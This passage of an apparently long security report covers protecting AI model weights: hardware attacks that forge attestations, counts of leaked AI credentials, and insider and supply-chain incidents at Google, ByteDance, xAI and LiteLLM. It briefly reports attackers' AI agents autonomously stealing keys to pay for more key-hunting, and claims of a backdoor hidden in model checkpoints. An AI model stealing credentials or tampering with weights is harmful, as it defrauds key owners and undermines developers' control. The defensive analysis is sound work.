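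### Why a hardware security module can't do the job

Hardware security modules keep secrets from the administrators of the servers that use them, but they are built for small secrets, such as signing keys, and short calculations. Model weights are too large for them. The weights can run to terabytes, and running the model takes many accelerators.

A module can still hold the master key that decrypts the weights' encryption keys. But once the key server releases a decryption key to a virtual machine, the module no longer protects anything in that machine.

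Modules also resist physical tampering, unlike ordinary servers. Some chip makers are adding similar protection to processors. AMD has announced a family of chips with a layer of sensors bonded to the back, which stops the chip from starting if someone tampers with it. The chips are meant for uses such as defence and networking equipment, not for running frontier models. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* reports that samples are due in the second half of 2027 and that AMD warns the chips are not tamper-proof.

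### Attacks through the memory slots

A server's main memory sits on modules that plug into the motherboard, so data has to leave the processor to get there. Someone who can open the server can put a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that an attacker could use an interposer to learn a protected program's pattern of memory use. Because of four newer attacks, defenders of the technology can no longer credibly reply that the equipment is expensive, as they could in 2020, when one estimate put it at about $170,000.

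| Attack | Equipment cost | Memory type | Features affected | What researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under €50 | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Readable contents of SGX memory; a break of AMD's attestation |
| WireTap (2025) | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | Intel SGX | An attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from inside an AMD virtual machine |
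| DDRop (2026) | $159 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | On TDX, readable memory and forged attestations; less on AMD |

These figures leave out the skill and months of research behind each attack, but all four teams published their methods.

KU Leuven, whose researchers built Battering RAM with colleagues in Birmingham, said that the weakness lies in the hardware design and has no easy fix. The WireTap team extracted its key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. Both attacks worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory, so companies with newer machines could consider themselves unaffected until late October 2025, when TEE.fail extended the approach to DDR5, the type in current servers.

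The weakness comes from how Intel's server chips encrypt memory. Intel's earlier consumer chips gave stronger guarantees but protected only up to 512 MB. To protect up to a terabyte, the server chips use a simpler scheme, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. An observer can therefore recognise repeated values without breaking the encryption. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used these repetitions in *TEE.fail* to recover an attestation key from a fully patched Intel machine. With that key, they could sign attestations for machines that had no protection.

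They also passed Nvidia's attestation check while running GPU programs without protection, by presenting an attestation from a different computer. They did not have to break into the GPU. A customer who checked carefully would have seen two valid signatures and concluded that her model was safe.

For model weights, a forged attestation may be more dangerous than reading a server's memory, because the attacker doesn't have to visit the data centre. Suppose a dishonest administrator can copy the encrypted weights but has no badge for the machine room. He could buy a server of the right type, extract its attestation key at home, and use it to forge proof that he is running approved software. If the key server accepts any genuine processor, it may send him the decryption key.

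The remedy is for the key server to accept only particular machines, so that an attacker has to reach one of them. Chuang and colleagues suggest listing individual processors known to be in secure places, or checking that a machine belongs to a trusted cloud. Blockchain systems were especially exposed because strangers could join with their own hardware, and some of their operators have begun to do both. Intel says that the owner of a group of servers can use the certificates they present during attestation to show which servers it controls.

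*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed that researchers could interfere with DDR5 memory as well as observe it. The processor can detect that memory is encrypted but not whether it is up to date, so if a change fails to reach the memory, the processor continues with the old data. On Intel's TDX, the researchers used this gap to read another virtual machine's memory and then restore it, leaving no sign of the intrusion on the victim. They also made a backdoored virtual machine pass attestation as a trusted one.

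After Battering RAM, Intel pointed customers to a stronger memory setting on its newer processors. That setting blocks part of DDRop. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers read a victim's memory only under the default setting, but they could forge attestations under either one. A developer who turns on the stronger setting therefore still needs a list of approved machines.

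### The makers' replies and the attacks that need no visit

Intel and AMD have mostly replied that they don't promise their products will stop physical attacks. Intel said it would not issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, for WireTap or Battering RAM, and it took the same position on the newer attack in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations. Both companies responded to DDRop in much the same way. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that no update can change how its current processors encrypt memory, so servers with these processors will probably stay vulnerable until their owners replace them.

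AMD has not applied the rule rigidly. For another attack that needed physical access, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* called the problem out of scope but still offered updates, released in December 2025, as an extra layer of defence.

The makers have a fair point, because they published these limits years before the attacks. But cloud companies offer confidential computing as protection from the cloud company, whose technicians open servers every day, and a customer who fully trusted those technicians would have less reason to buy it.

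Other attacks need no physical access and are a more direct threat from someone with root. In April 2026, researchers disclosed Fabricked, a software-only attack that let a malicious cloud operator read the memory of AMD's protected virtual machines and forge their attestations. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* explains that it worked partly because the operator controls the firmware that sets up the connections inside the processor. AMD issued firmware updates. In September, *Mior* (2026) described a second software-only attack on the same connections, with similar results.

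Makers can often fix software attacks, unlike the memory-slot attacks, and a key server can reject machines whose attestations report old firmware. But that check relies on a secret in the chip, and an attacker who has extracted it, as researchers did on EPYC Milan, may be able to make an outdated machine look current. A developer would be wise to keep the older processors off its approved list.

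### Locks and supervision in the machine room

Up-to-date software and a list of approved machines should prevent an administrator working from home from reading the weights. But she could read them if she or someone helping her spent a few minutes at the right server. The defence against remote administrators therefore depends on locks, badges and supervision in the machine room. *TEE Anchor* (2026) likewise notes that machines in closely guarded data centres resist these attacks better because the attacker has to install a device.

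All the memory-slot attacks on virtual machines also require the attacker to control the server's software. In a company where nobody has both root access and a badge for the machine room, an attacker normally needs two people. If 20 people have root and 50 technicians have badges, with the same illustrative 1% annual risk of compromise for each person as before, the chance that at least one root holder is compromised in a year is 18%, but the chance of at least one in each group is only about 7%. If ten people have both kinds of access, there is a nearly 10% chance that at least one of them is compromised and could carry out the attack without an accomplice.

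Formally separating root access from physical access is not enough, because people can copy or lend badges. Somebody should watch whenever a technician opens a server that handles weights, and check afterwards that nothing has been added. This inspection matters more now than it did in 2025, because DDRop's interposer board is compact and runs at full speed. Earlier DDR5 interposers were bulky and slowed the memory, which gave the operator a chance to notice them.

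Security guards cannot block every route to the hardware. De Meulemeester and colleagues also list tampering during delivery and access compelled by a government. A developer can inspect new memory modules before installing them, but it has little defence against a government that can order the cloud company to grant access.

When a developer rents servers from a cloud company, it is harder to verify that no one works as both an administrator and a technician. The cloud company employs both groups, and the developer usually has to take the company's word that they are separate. A developer with its own building can check the door records itself.

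### Deployment by late 2026

The basic products have been on sale for some time. According to a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Nvidia's first confidential GPU, the H100, dates to 2023, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon were all promoting confidential computing for AI on their clouds by 2024. Bicakci reports that Microsoft's Azure offers a service that runs a language model inside a TDX virtual machine and publishes the list of approved software. Bicakci also notes that Anthropic has published a technical approach to confidential inference (running a finished model under this protection). The publication does not show that Anthropic uses this approach for all its models.

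Google's Private AI Compute service runs Gemini models in protected areas on the company's own accelerators, called TPUs, as Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) describe in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*. In November 2026, AMD announced that its processors were hosting Google's TPU 8tx, which AMD called the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing. This protection covers further training as well as inference. Weights stay encrypted in the host processor's memory and on the way to the TPU, which relies on hardware isolation during computation.

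Much of this deployment is meant to reassure customers that the cloud company can't see their data. The same technology can hide a developer's weights from its own administrators, but only if the developer also gives up routine logins inside the virtual machine and protects every other copy. Wang and colleagues point out that a copy that leaves the protected environment works as well as the original. An encrypted server does not protect checkpoints on a researcher's laptop. It is unclear from public announcements whether any leading developer has shielded a frontier model from its own root-access administrators throughout training.

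*AI Security Priorities*, which drew on more than 20 specialists from industry, government and research, ranked implementing confidential computing fourth in importance among the areas it considered. Developing a tamper-proof "secure weight module", specialised hardware to protect weights from theft or misuse, came eighth. Several of the paper's authors work for companies that could profit from its advice, but their disclosed interests are more in auditing, security testing and the oversight of AI agents than in protected hardware. The panel was small, so the exact rankings mean little. But the high ranking for implementation, three years after the first confidential GPU, suggests that the panel thought much of the work remained.

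## Counts of leaked credentials

Many credentials reach attackers because somebody left them in a public place. For example, a programmer might put an API key in her code to test something, then publish the code, forgetting the key is there. Several groups have counted such leaks, and security firms have worked out what thieves took in particular attacks. The totals range from under 2,000 to over 28 million, largely because the researchers counted different things.

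### Finding a key and checking that it works

Many keys have a recognisable format, such as a fixed prefix, so a scanner can search text for strings that fit. Some matches are examples or random identifiers, and others are real keys that the owner has cancelled. Careful researchers therefore check whether each match is live by using it to make a harmless request to the service that issued it, such as asking whose key it is, and seeing whether the service accepts the key.

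Checking whether credentials work can greatly reduce a count. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched the home pages of about 10 million websites as a browser had loaded them in September 2025. They found about 2 million possible credentials for 14 services, but only 1,748 (0.09%) worked. Most of the false matches came from one loose search pattern for GitHub, a code-hosting site. OpenAI's keys are easier to recognise, and 181 of 1,037 matches worked. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found 572 matches for API keys in posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but without a live check it is hard to tell how many of them work.

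Demir and colleagues work at universities, but they used a free scanner from the firm Truffle Security. Most other counts come from companies that sell scanning or related protection, and high counts help their sales. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cautions that a vendor's measurement is "not a census", because the total depends on which credentials the scanner recognises, how it handles duplicates and whether it checks that the credentials work.

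### Tokens that opened private models

Lanyado (2023), in *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*, described an early search by the security firm Lasso for access tokens to Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share AI models. Lasso searched Hugging Face and GitHub, then sent each token it found to a Hugging Face function that returns the token's owner and permissions.

Lasso found 1,681 live tokens, which gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Google. Of these tokens, 655 could change files as well as read them, and Lasso used one to create a test entry in the account for Meta's Llama models. Together, the tokens gave access to more than 10,000 private models. Many of the organisations revoked their tokens on the day Lasso told them. The count is three years old, but it is still unusual because Lasso checked what each token could do.

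In 2025, the cloud security firm Wiz looked for leaks from the companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI companies. Wiz's *Exposure Report* found that 65% of those on GitHub had leaked at least one verified credential. Wiz searched old versions of code, deleted copies and employees' personal projects, which many scans skip. One company with no public code of its own still had a leak.

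One token leaked in a deleted copy of some code gave access to about 1,000 private models at a company that Wiz did not name. The 65% figure counts that company the same as one that leaked a minor key, so it does not measure how many of these firms could have lost model weights.

### Public web pages and public code

Leon (2025), in *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, reported that Truffle Security scanned 400 terabytes of December 2024 data from Common Crawl and found 11,908 live credentials. Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages that many developers use to train models. Despite the title, the firm did not have access to DeepSeek's own training data. Leon suggested that models may learn from such pages to put passwords directly in code. The scan shows that training data can contain many such examples, but it did not measure how much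 they affect models' output.

Few of these credentials seem to have much to do with AI. The most common type was Mailchimp keys, of which there were nearly 1,500 different ones. Mailchimp is an email marketing service. Demir and colleagues criticised the scan for missing keys that a page loads after it opens, and for including some that their owners meant to be public. The true number of dangerous keys could therefore be higher or lower than 11,908.

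The largest count is in GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). GitGuardian, which sells scanning software, searched new public code on GitHub and found 28.65 million new credentials in 2025, up 34% from 2024. It counted 1,275,105 credentials for AI services, up 81%. Not all the credentials were live, because GitGuardian counts matches with a distinctive enough format without checking them.

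The total number of leaked credentials grew more slowly than the number of changes to public code, which rose 43%, so there were slightly fewer leaks per change than the year before. Leaks of AI keys grew faster than the number of changes. But GitGuardian added 105 detectors in 2025, many of them for AI services, so part of the increase may reflect better detection.

The figures for AI services are also hard to reconcile. GitGuardian reports that AI services account for 3.4% of the credentials it can link to a specific service. That would be about 540,000, less than half of the headline figure, which may include keys identified in other ways. An increase in AI key leaks is plausible because far more people now use them, but the exact figure deserves less confidence.

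AI coding tools may have contributed to the leaks for a time. According to GitGuardian, code changes that developers made with Anthropic's Claude Code leaked credentials at about twice the average rate over 2025, but the rate had fallen to the human level by December.

### How long leaked keys keep working

In January 2026, GitGuardian retested leaked credentials that it had found and confirmed as live in 2022, and over 64% still worked. A year earlier, nearly 70% had worked, so owners had cancelled fewer than one in ten of the remaining credentials in twelve months. Owners who don't replace a leaked credential soon after the leak seem unlikely to replace it later.

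This result may not apply to AI keys, because most of today's AI services were new or did not exist in 2022. In more recent data from Demir and colleagues, live keys found on websites had been visible for an average of 12 months. That average is probably longer than a typical leak lasts, because a search on one date is more likely to find a key that stays up for years than one removed the same day.

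Owners often act when warned. After Demir and colleagues emailed the affected organisations, about half of the exposed credentials were gone from the websites within two weeks. But almost half of Wiz's warnings failed to arrive or got no reply.

### React2Keys

A company can also lose keys that it never published. React2Shell is a flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, that lets a stranger run code on a vulnerable server without logging in. A fix has been available since December 2025, but many servers still lacked it in November 2026. According to *React2Keys*, a report by the security firm CloudSEK, an attacker used the flaw between 9 and 19 November to steal over 50,000 credentials from more than 19,000 servers. The report linked the victims to over 400 organisations. *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported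 that 2,989 of these credentials were for AI services, which is about 6%.

The attacker's software checked public registers of new website certificates every three minutes to find new sites soon after their owners set them up. It broke into the vulnerable servers and copied the keys the websites used to reach other services. According to Clubic's *En dix jours, un pirate dérobe plus de 50 000 identifiants* (2026), the attacker then sorted the keys by estimated value and sent requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models to see which AI keys worked and what limits they had. He used victims' Claude Code subscriptions and cloud accounts to expand the campaign. He also added his own SSH key to the servers so that installing the fix later would not shut him out.

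According to Mint's *Hackers steal over 50,000 AI, cloud, access keys in 10 days* (2026), the server count comes from the attacker's own list. The list is good evidence of what he took, but not of how many of the keys still worked.

Other campaigns against similar servers have produced very different numbers. Cisco Talos' *UAT-10608* counted at least 766 servers in a campaign that used the same flaw, while Underhill's *59K Servers Hacked in 48 Hours* (2025) reported a campaign much larger than React2Keys. The share of AI keys also varies. AI providers were the largest category of stolen credentials in a campaign that The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* described in April 2026.

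The 2,989 AI keys are far fewer than GitGuardian's 1.3 million, but a thief certainly had all 2,989 and was testing which ones he could use. Most of the keys GitGuardian counted may never have reached a thief.

### The market in stolen AI access

Stolen AI keys sell because the best models are expensive and AI companies don't offer them everywhere. Unit 42, the research group of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, describes a grey market of "transfer stations" that advertise cheap access to leading models, often on Chinese marketplaces such as Taobao. A customer buys credit and sends requests to the seller, whose server forwards them to the AI company, often with a stolen key. The AI company then bills the key's owner.

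People who sell access to AI models through leaked keys spread requests across many keys so that no single victim's bill rises enough to raise an alarm. In early 2025, the security firm Sysdig found a server that pooled 55 DeepSeek keys, according to Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys*.

Unit 42 has handled cases in which thieves used an exposed key within minutes and ran up nearly a million dollars in charges before the victim stopped them. Many AI services set no spending limit by default and bill later, and victims are unlikely to get the money back. Typical losses are probably much smaller, since companies call in a firm like Unit 42 when something has gone badly wrong.

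Infosecurity Magazine's *Fifteen JetBrains Marketplace Plugins Found Stealing API Keys* reported on coding assistants that worked as advertised but also sent each user's AI key to the attacker. Developers had installed them about 70,000 times, though some installations may not have involved a key. The plugins also had a paid tier that gave customers a key, and the researchers suspect that these keys came from other victims.

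Other thieves use the stolen access themselves. For about a month from 3 October 2026, attackers' AI agents stole keys from poorly protected AI applications and used them to pay for the models that searched for more keys. Amazon's investigators found this activity, and Cybernews reported it in *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*.

Buyers also take a risk, because the seller can read their requests or secretly give them a worse model. Unit 42 also warns that rival states could use cheap access to train their own models. A thief might copy some of a model's abilities that way but would not have its weights.

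### What the counts leave out

A key that only grants use of a model lets a thief send requests and run up a bill, but not read or change the weights, because the AI company's servers return only the model's answers. Most of the AI keys in these counts are probably of this kind, so even a million leaked keys are weak evidence about the risk of weight theft.

Most counts of leaked credentials give a search engine key the same weight as credentials that matter far more. A Hugging Face token with access to a private model lets its holder download the weights. A cloud key may give access to the storage that holds a company's checkpoints. In early 2026, GitGuardian found over 180 leaked credentials in public workspaces of an AI agent called OpenClaw, including Kubernetes credentials that gave full access to a financial company's cluster.

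Researchers usually stop once they know that a key works, partly because finding out what it gives access to could mean entering someone else's system. Attackers aren't held back by this concern, and in the campaign that Amazon investigated, the operators told their agents to grade every stolen credential by what it could access.

Counts of public leaks also miss credentials exposed inside companies. GitGuardian found at least one credential in 32% of internal code repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones. Among the internal leaks it studied, 28% were entirely outside code, such as in chat messages and support tickets. Outsiders can't search these, but a dishonest employee or an AI agent with access to the company's systems can. OpenAI's agents found exposed tokens in the 2026 incident covered below.

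Scans of public code can miss keys and session cookies that malware steals from laptops. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* describes software that searches this stolen data for logins to AI services. A scan of public code would also miss the archive of credentials stolen in the LiteLLM attack, which the next section covers.

Duplicates can inflate counts of leaked credentials. GitGuardian examined data that the Shai-Hulud 2 malware collected from 6,943 machines. It contained 294,842 copies of credentials but only 33,185 different ones, of which at least 3,760 still worked. The number of copies was therefore up to about 78 times the number of working credentials.

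Counting only live keys can miss some that work, because not all keys can be tested automatically. A private key to a company's own server, for example, may be impossible to test without knowing which server it opens. GitGuardian had 1.3 million keys that couldn't be tested automatically and rated 17,000 of them as critical.

### Short lifetimes, narrow scope and scanning

Short credential lifetimes would have made most of the public leaks harmless. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend that access tokens expire within an hour. If every credential did, practically none of those in a months-old web archive would work, and neither would those GitGuardian found in 2022.

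Short-lived tokens help less against a thief who acts at once. If he could run up a million dollars in charges over a week at a steady rate, a one-hour token would limit him to about $6,000. But if the token opens the storage that holds the weights, an hour on a 10-gigabit connection is enough to copy 4.5 terabytes. An attacker who still controls the server, as in React2Keys, can also steal each new token.

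Many developers of AI tools have not adopted short-lived credentials. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect AI models to other software. Of these servers, 53% relied on fixed keys and only 8.5% used OAuth, which can issue temporary tokens.

Limiting each token to the models its owner is working on protects weights better than making the token read-only. In Lasso's search, 39% of the live tokens could change files, and many of their owners probably only needed to download something. Read-only tokens would have prevented tampering but not the copying of private models. With the narrower limit, the token that Wiz found would have exposed perhaps one or two models rather than about 1,000.

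For keys that give paid access to models, a spending limit has much the same effect, but only if a thief can't use the stolen credential to raise it. Unit 42 notes that attackers who take over a privileged developer's account can remove billing limits, create new keys and turn off alerts.

Automatic scanning works best before publication. GitHub's scanner can block code that contains a key, but only if it supports the key's format, and new AI companies appear faster than scanners can add their formats. GitGuardian found 113,000 new DeepSeek keys in 2025 and attributes such leaks partly to this delay. Scanning the original code can also miss keys. Of the keys that Demir and colleagues found in websites' JavaScript, 62% appeared only in the finished files that the developers' build tools had produced.

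Once a key has been published, finding it achieves little unless somebody cancels it. GitGuardian sent 2.5 million warning emails in 2025, yet most of the old keys it retested still worked. Contacting the company that issued the key seems more effective. Truffle Security did this because it could not write to about 12,000 website owners, and the issuers helped cancel or replace several thousand keys. GitHub already revokes some of its own tokens automatically when they appear in public code. An AI company could do the same with its keys, though this would occasionally break a customer's product without warning.

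Public scanning would not have helped the victims of React2Keys, because the attacker took the keys from the victims' servers. Victims have to install the fix, remove the attacker's SSH key and replace every credential the server could read.

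## Incidents in which people stole or misused access

Court papers and company notices show what people did with access to AI systems, while a leaked key shows only that a stranger could have got in. These accounts may be slanted, because prosecutors want convictions and companies want to look careful. All the cases in this section involve people, and the next section covers a breach by AI agents.

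### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on software that helps its AI data centres use GPUs efficiently. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), his job entitled him to read confidential documents about Google's chips, its AI machines and the software that manages them. The indictment doesn't specify whether he had root access, but he didn't need it to read those documents.

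Prosecutors said that between May 2022 and May 2023 he copied text from Google's files into the Notes app on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. Google's software monitored transfers out of its network, but this method helped him avoid immediate detection. The indictment lists more than 1,000 files, while Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* gives the figure at trial as more than 500. In the same period, a Chinese startup offered him a job as chief technology officer and he then founded another, but he did not tell Google about either.

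On 4, 6 and 8 December 2023, while Ding was in China, a colleague whom Mint describes as an intern scanned Ding's badge at his US office, so Google's door records showed him arriving there. The colleague later told Google that Ding had asked for this. The scans played no part in copying the files, and they could have exposed Ding, because Google's security team received an alert if somebody's badge and network login appeared in different places. The indictment does not say whether the scans triggered an alert.

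Google did notice when Ding uploaded more files from China on 2 December, to a second personal account. On 8 December he told an investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted every copy. Three weeks later Google learned that he had presented himself as a startup's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It then suspended his network access, locked his laptop, searched his past activity and found a year of earlier uploads. Camera footage from the entrance showed the colleague with the badge. By this time Ding had resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing.

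A hardware security key or a second approver at login would have made little difference, because Ding was using his own account for documents he was allowed to read. Google had already restricted those documents to staff whose work related to them. RAND's output limits for weights would not have caught him either. A full search of his upload history on 8 December would probably have helped more. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the Justice Department said he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before leaving Google, which would be after he signed the statement.

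In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stand. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

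### Sabotage at two Chinese companies

ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, dismissed an intern named Tian Keyu in August 2024. It then sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), as Shine's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* reports. ByteDance alleged that in June and July he had tampered with code to disrupt a research project's training runs because he was unhappy with how the company allocated computing power.

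Anonymous accounts from people who said they had worked with him went much further. ChinaTalk's *ByteDance gets Suxtnet'd, Taiwan Healthcare and Internet Democracy* translates their claims that he altered software shared across the cluster, stopped large experiments at random, changed colleagues' model weights and hid a backdoor in checkpoints. They also said he attended the daily meetings where colleagues tried to find the fault, and used what he heard to adjust his attacks. Nobody has publicly tested these claims. ByteDance said that online estimates of tens of millions of dollars in losses were grossly exaggerated, and that the damage affected one research project and not its main models.

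In an October 2026 interview with Bloomberg, summarised in IT之家's *挑战李飞飞*, Tian admitted stopping a program another intern was running. He said he wanted to free computing power for other researchers, and called it tit for tat. A court found that he had broken his contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan and forfeit all his wages. The admission and the judgment support a much smaller offence than the anonymous accounts describe.

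It is unclear whether Tian had root on any machine. If the anonymous accounts are right, he might not have needed it. Any job that loads shared software runs whatever code someone has added to it, and some checkpoint formats can carry code that runs when a colleague opens the file. Requiring a second person to review changes to shared software would guard against tampering, and using a checkpoint format that holds only numbers would guard against hidden code. A scheduler that lets users stop only their own jobs would have prevented the act Tian admits to.

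A case in Beijing from the same summer did involve root access. Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) describes an engineer named Wang, who worked on AI-generated short dramas. In July and August 2024, his department told staff three times to move their data to a new cluster because the department was about to lose its right to use the old one. Wang acknowledged the notices, but on 3 September he logged in to the old cluster with his username and password, which still worked.

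He looked for his own department's folder and found nothing there. He then tried to list the files of the company's AI games department. When the system was slow to respond, he used top-level administrator rights to force the deletion of everything in the directory, then went home. Maintenance staff noticed and stopped the command 17 hours later, after it had erased 89 terabytes, including years of training material and models the company had built itself.

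Wang said he thought the data was no longer needed. Prosecutors found that he had agreed to let an outside engineer secretly use the company's computing power, and concluded that he was clearing space for the engineer's models. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay 204,000 yuan in compensation. His appeal failed. His sentence was much longer than Ding's, though the two men broke different laws in different countries.

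Closing the old accounts on the day the department lost its rights would have prevented the deletion. The company had announced the change but relied on staff to comply. An engineer who made short dramas also had no obvious need for root access to the game developers' files. Even with the accounts open, an alarm for mass deletion would have saved most of the data. The command erased about 5 terabytes an hour on average.

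### The changes to Grok's instructions

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions publicly on the social network X. Like other chatbots, it works from a system prompt, a set of written instructions that the company places before every conversation. Anyone who can edit the prompt can change how Grok behaves for all its users without modifying the model's weights.

In February 2025, somebody changed Grok's prompt to make it disregard sources that described Elon Musk and Donald Trump as spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had made the change without approval, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Somebody changed the prompt again at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. Users noticed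 quickly because the replies were public and very strange, and xAI restored the earlier prompt.

xAI already had a review process for prompt changes. Its statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces, said that the person had "circumvented" it. The company promised further checks so that no employee could change the prompt without review, a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publication of its prompts on GitHub. The statement did not name the person or explain how they had avoided the review, so "unauthorized" is xAI's own description and nobody outside the company has confirmed it.

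xAI was right to require review of changes to Grok's prompt, but it already had a version of that rule before May 2025. The rule protects the prompt only if the server rejects unreviewed text. Otherwise, anyone with write access can ignore it. After Grok posted antisemitic messages that July, members of Congress wrote to xAI to ask which checks it had put in place (US Senate, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025). Publishing the prompts helps outsiders a little, but they can't tell whether Grok is using the published version.

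### Links and keys left in public

In July 2020, Microsoft's AI researchers published a link on GitHub so that other people could download some image-recognition models. The link contained an access token for an Azure storage account. In September 2023, Wiz reported that the token mistakenly gave access to the entire account instead of one folder. This exposed 38 terabytes of data, including backups of two employees' computers, which contained passwords, private keys and over 30,000 internal messages.

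Visitors could also overwrite and delete files. Wiz said an attacker could have planted malicious code in the models, because their file format could carry it. This would have put anyone who downloaded the models from Microsoft's page at risk. Microsoft cancelled the token two days after Wiz reported the leak, and said no customer data had been exposed.

The token should have expired in October 2021, but somebody extended it to 2051. It was also easy to forget because Azure keeps no list of such tokens, which an employee can create on her own computer by signing them with the storage account's key. Administrators may have to replace that key to cancel a token. The mistake would have been almost harmless if the token had been read-only, limited to the one folder, and valid for a few weeks.

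In July 2025 an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency published a script on GitHub that contained an API key for xAI. The journalist Brian Krebs reported that the key worked with at least 52 of xAI's models, including a version of Grok released days earlier. Like most leaked AI keys, it gave no access to the models' weights. GitGuardian warned the employee, who took the code down, but the key still worked when Krebs published his article.

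xAI could have cancelled the key itself. Krebs had described a similar lapse two months earlier, when one of xAI's own staff left a key to unreleased models on GitHub. GitGuardian had warned that person too, and the key remained valid for almost two months.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a free program that connects a company's software to the AI models it uses. It often holds API keys for all of them, which makes it valuable to thieves. In March 2026, criminals reached it through Trivy, a widely used tool that checks software for security flaws.

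The group TeamPCP used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy on 19 March. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* explains that LiteLLM's build pipeline installed Trivy automatically and ran it with access to the pipeline's secrets. Those included the tokens LiteLLM used to publish releases on PyPI, the site where most Python programmers download software. On 24 March the attackers used these tokens to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM.

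The malicious versions of LiteLLM were live for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). They searched each machine for SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords, and sent any they found to the attackers. Many of the affected systems were build pipelines, which download the newest version of a program whenever they run, often unsupervised.

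In August the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153 GB archive of the stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung and Cisco. CloudSEK reached a similar total, but stressed that it had counted exposed organisations, not confirmed break-ins. The files were also difficult to attribute. One set contained an email address from the broadcaster SiriusXM but came from a subsidiary, and many files had no identifiable owner.

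An archive of stolen credentials was five months old when the security researcher Kevin Beaumont asked one of the largest US technology companies about its credentials in it. They should have been useless by then, and the company said it had replaced them all. Its rules allowed outsiders to test credentials, so Beaumont tried them, and almost all still worked.

Two ordinary precautions would have broken this chain. LiteLLM could have pinned Trivy to a specific version, so that a new release did not run until somebody had approved it. It could also have run the scanner in a part of the pipeline without access to publishing tokens, since a scanner doesn't need to publish code. LiteLLM's official Docker image was unaffected because its dependencies were pinned.

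### The master key that nobody revoked

LiteLLM tightened its release process after the March attack. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* describes signed releases and a publishing account that worked only from one laptop in the office. An attacker with stolen tokens could not have used that account from elsewhere. This was one of the few public examples of an AI software company tying a dangerous permission to a physical object.

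The next attack began on 27 May, when an employee accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to LiteLLM's Agent Platform, a system for running AI agents. The team noticed quickly, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but failed to cancel the master key. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports this from the company's own investigation.

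An attacker used the key on 10 October, 136 days after the leak. The platform held a GitHub token so that agents could propose code changes. The token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, not to a separate account for the agents, and carried all of the owner's rights. The attacker used the token to run short jobs in the company's pipeline that sent back the tokens of two more engineers, then deleted the job records.

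The attacker returned on 21 October. He switched off the protections on LiteLLM's code and pointed the release pipeline at a copy of the project he controlled, whose address differed from the real one by a hyphen. Releases normally needed one engineer to start them and the account on the office laptop to approve them. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to publish fixes more often, so any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker used one stolen token to start a release and another to approve it.

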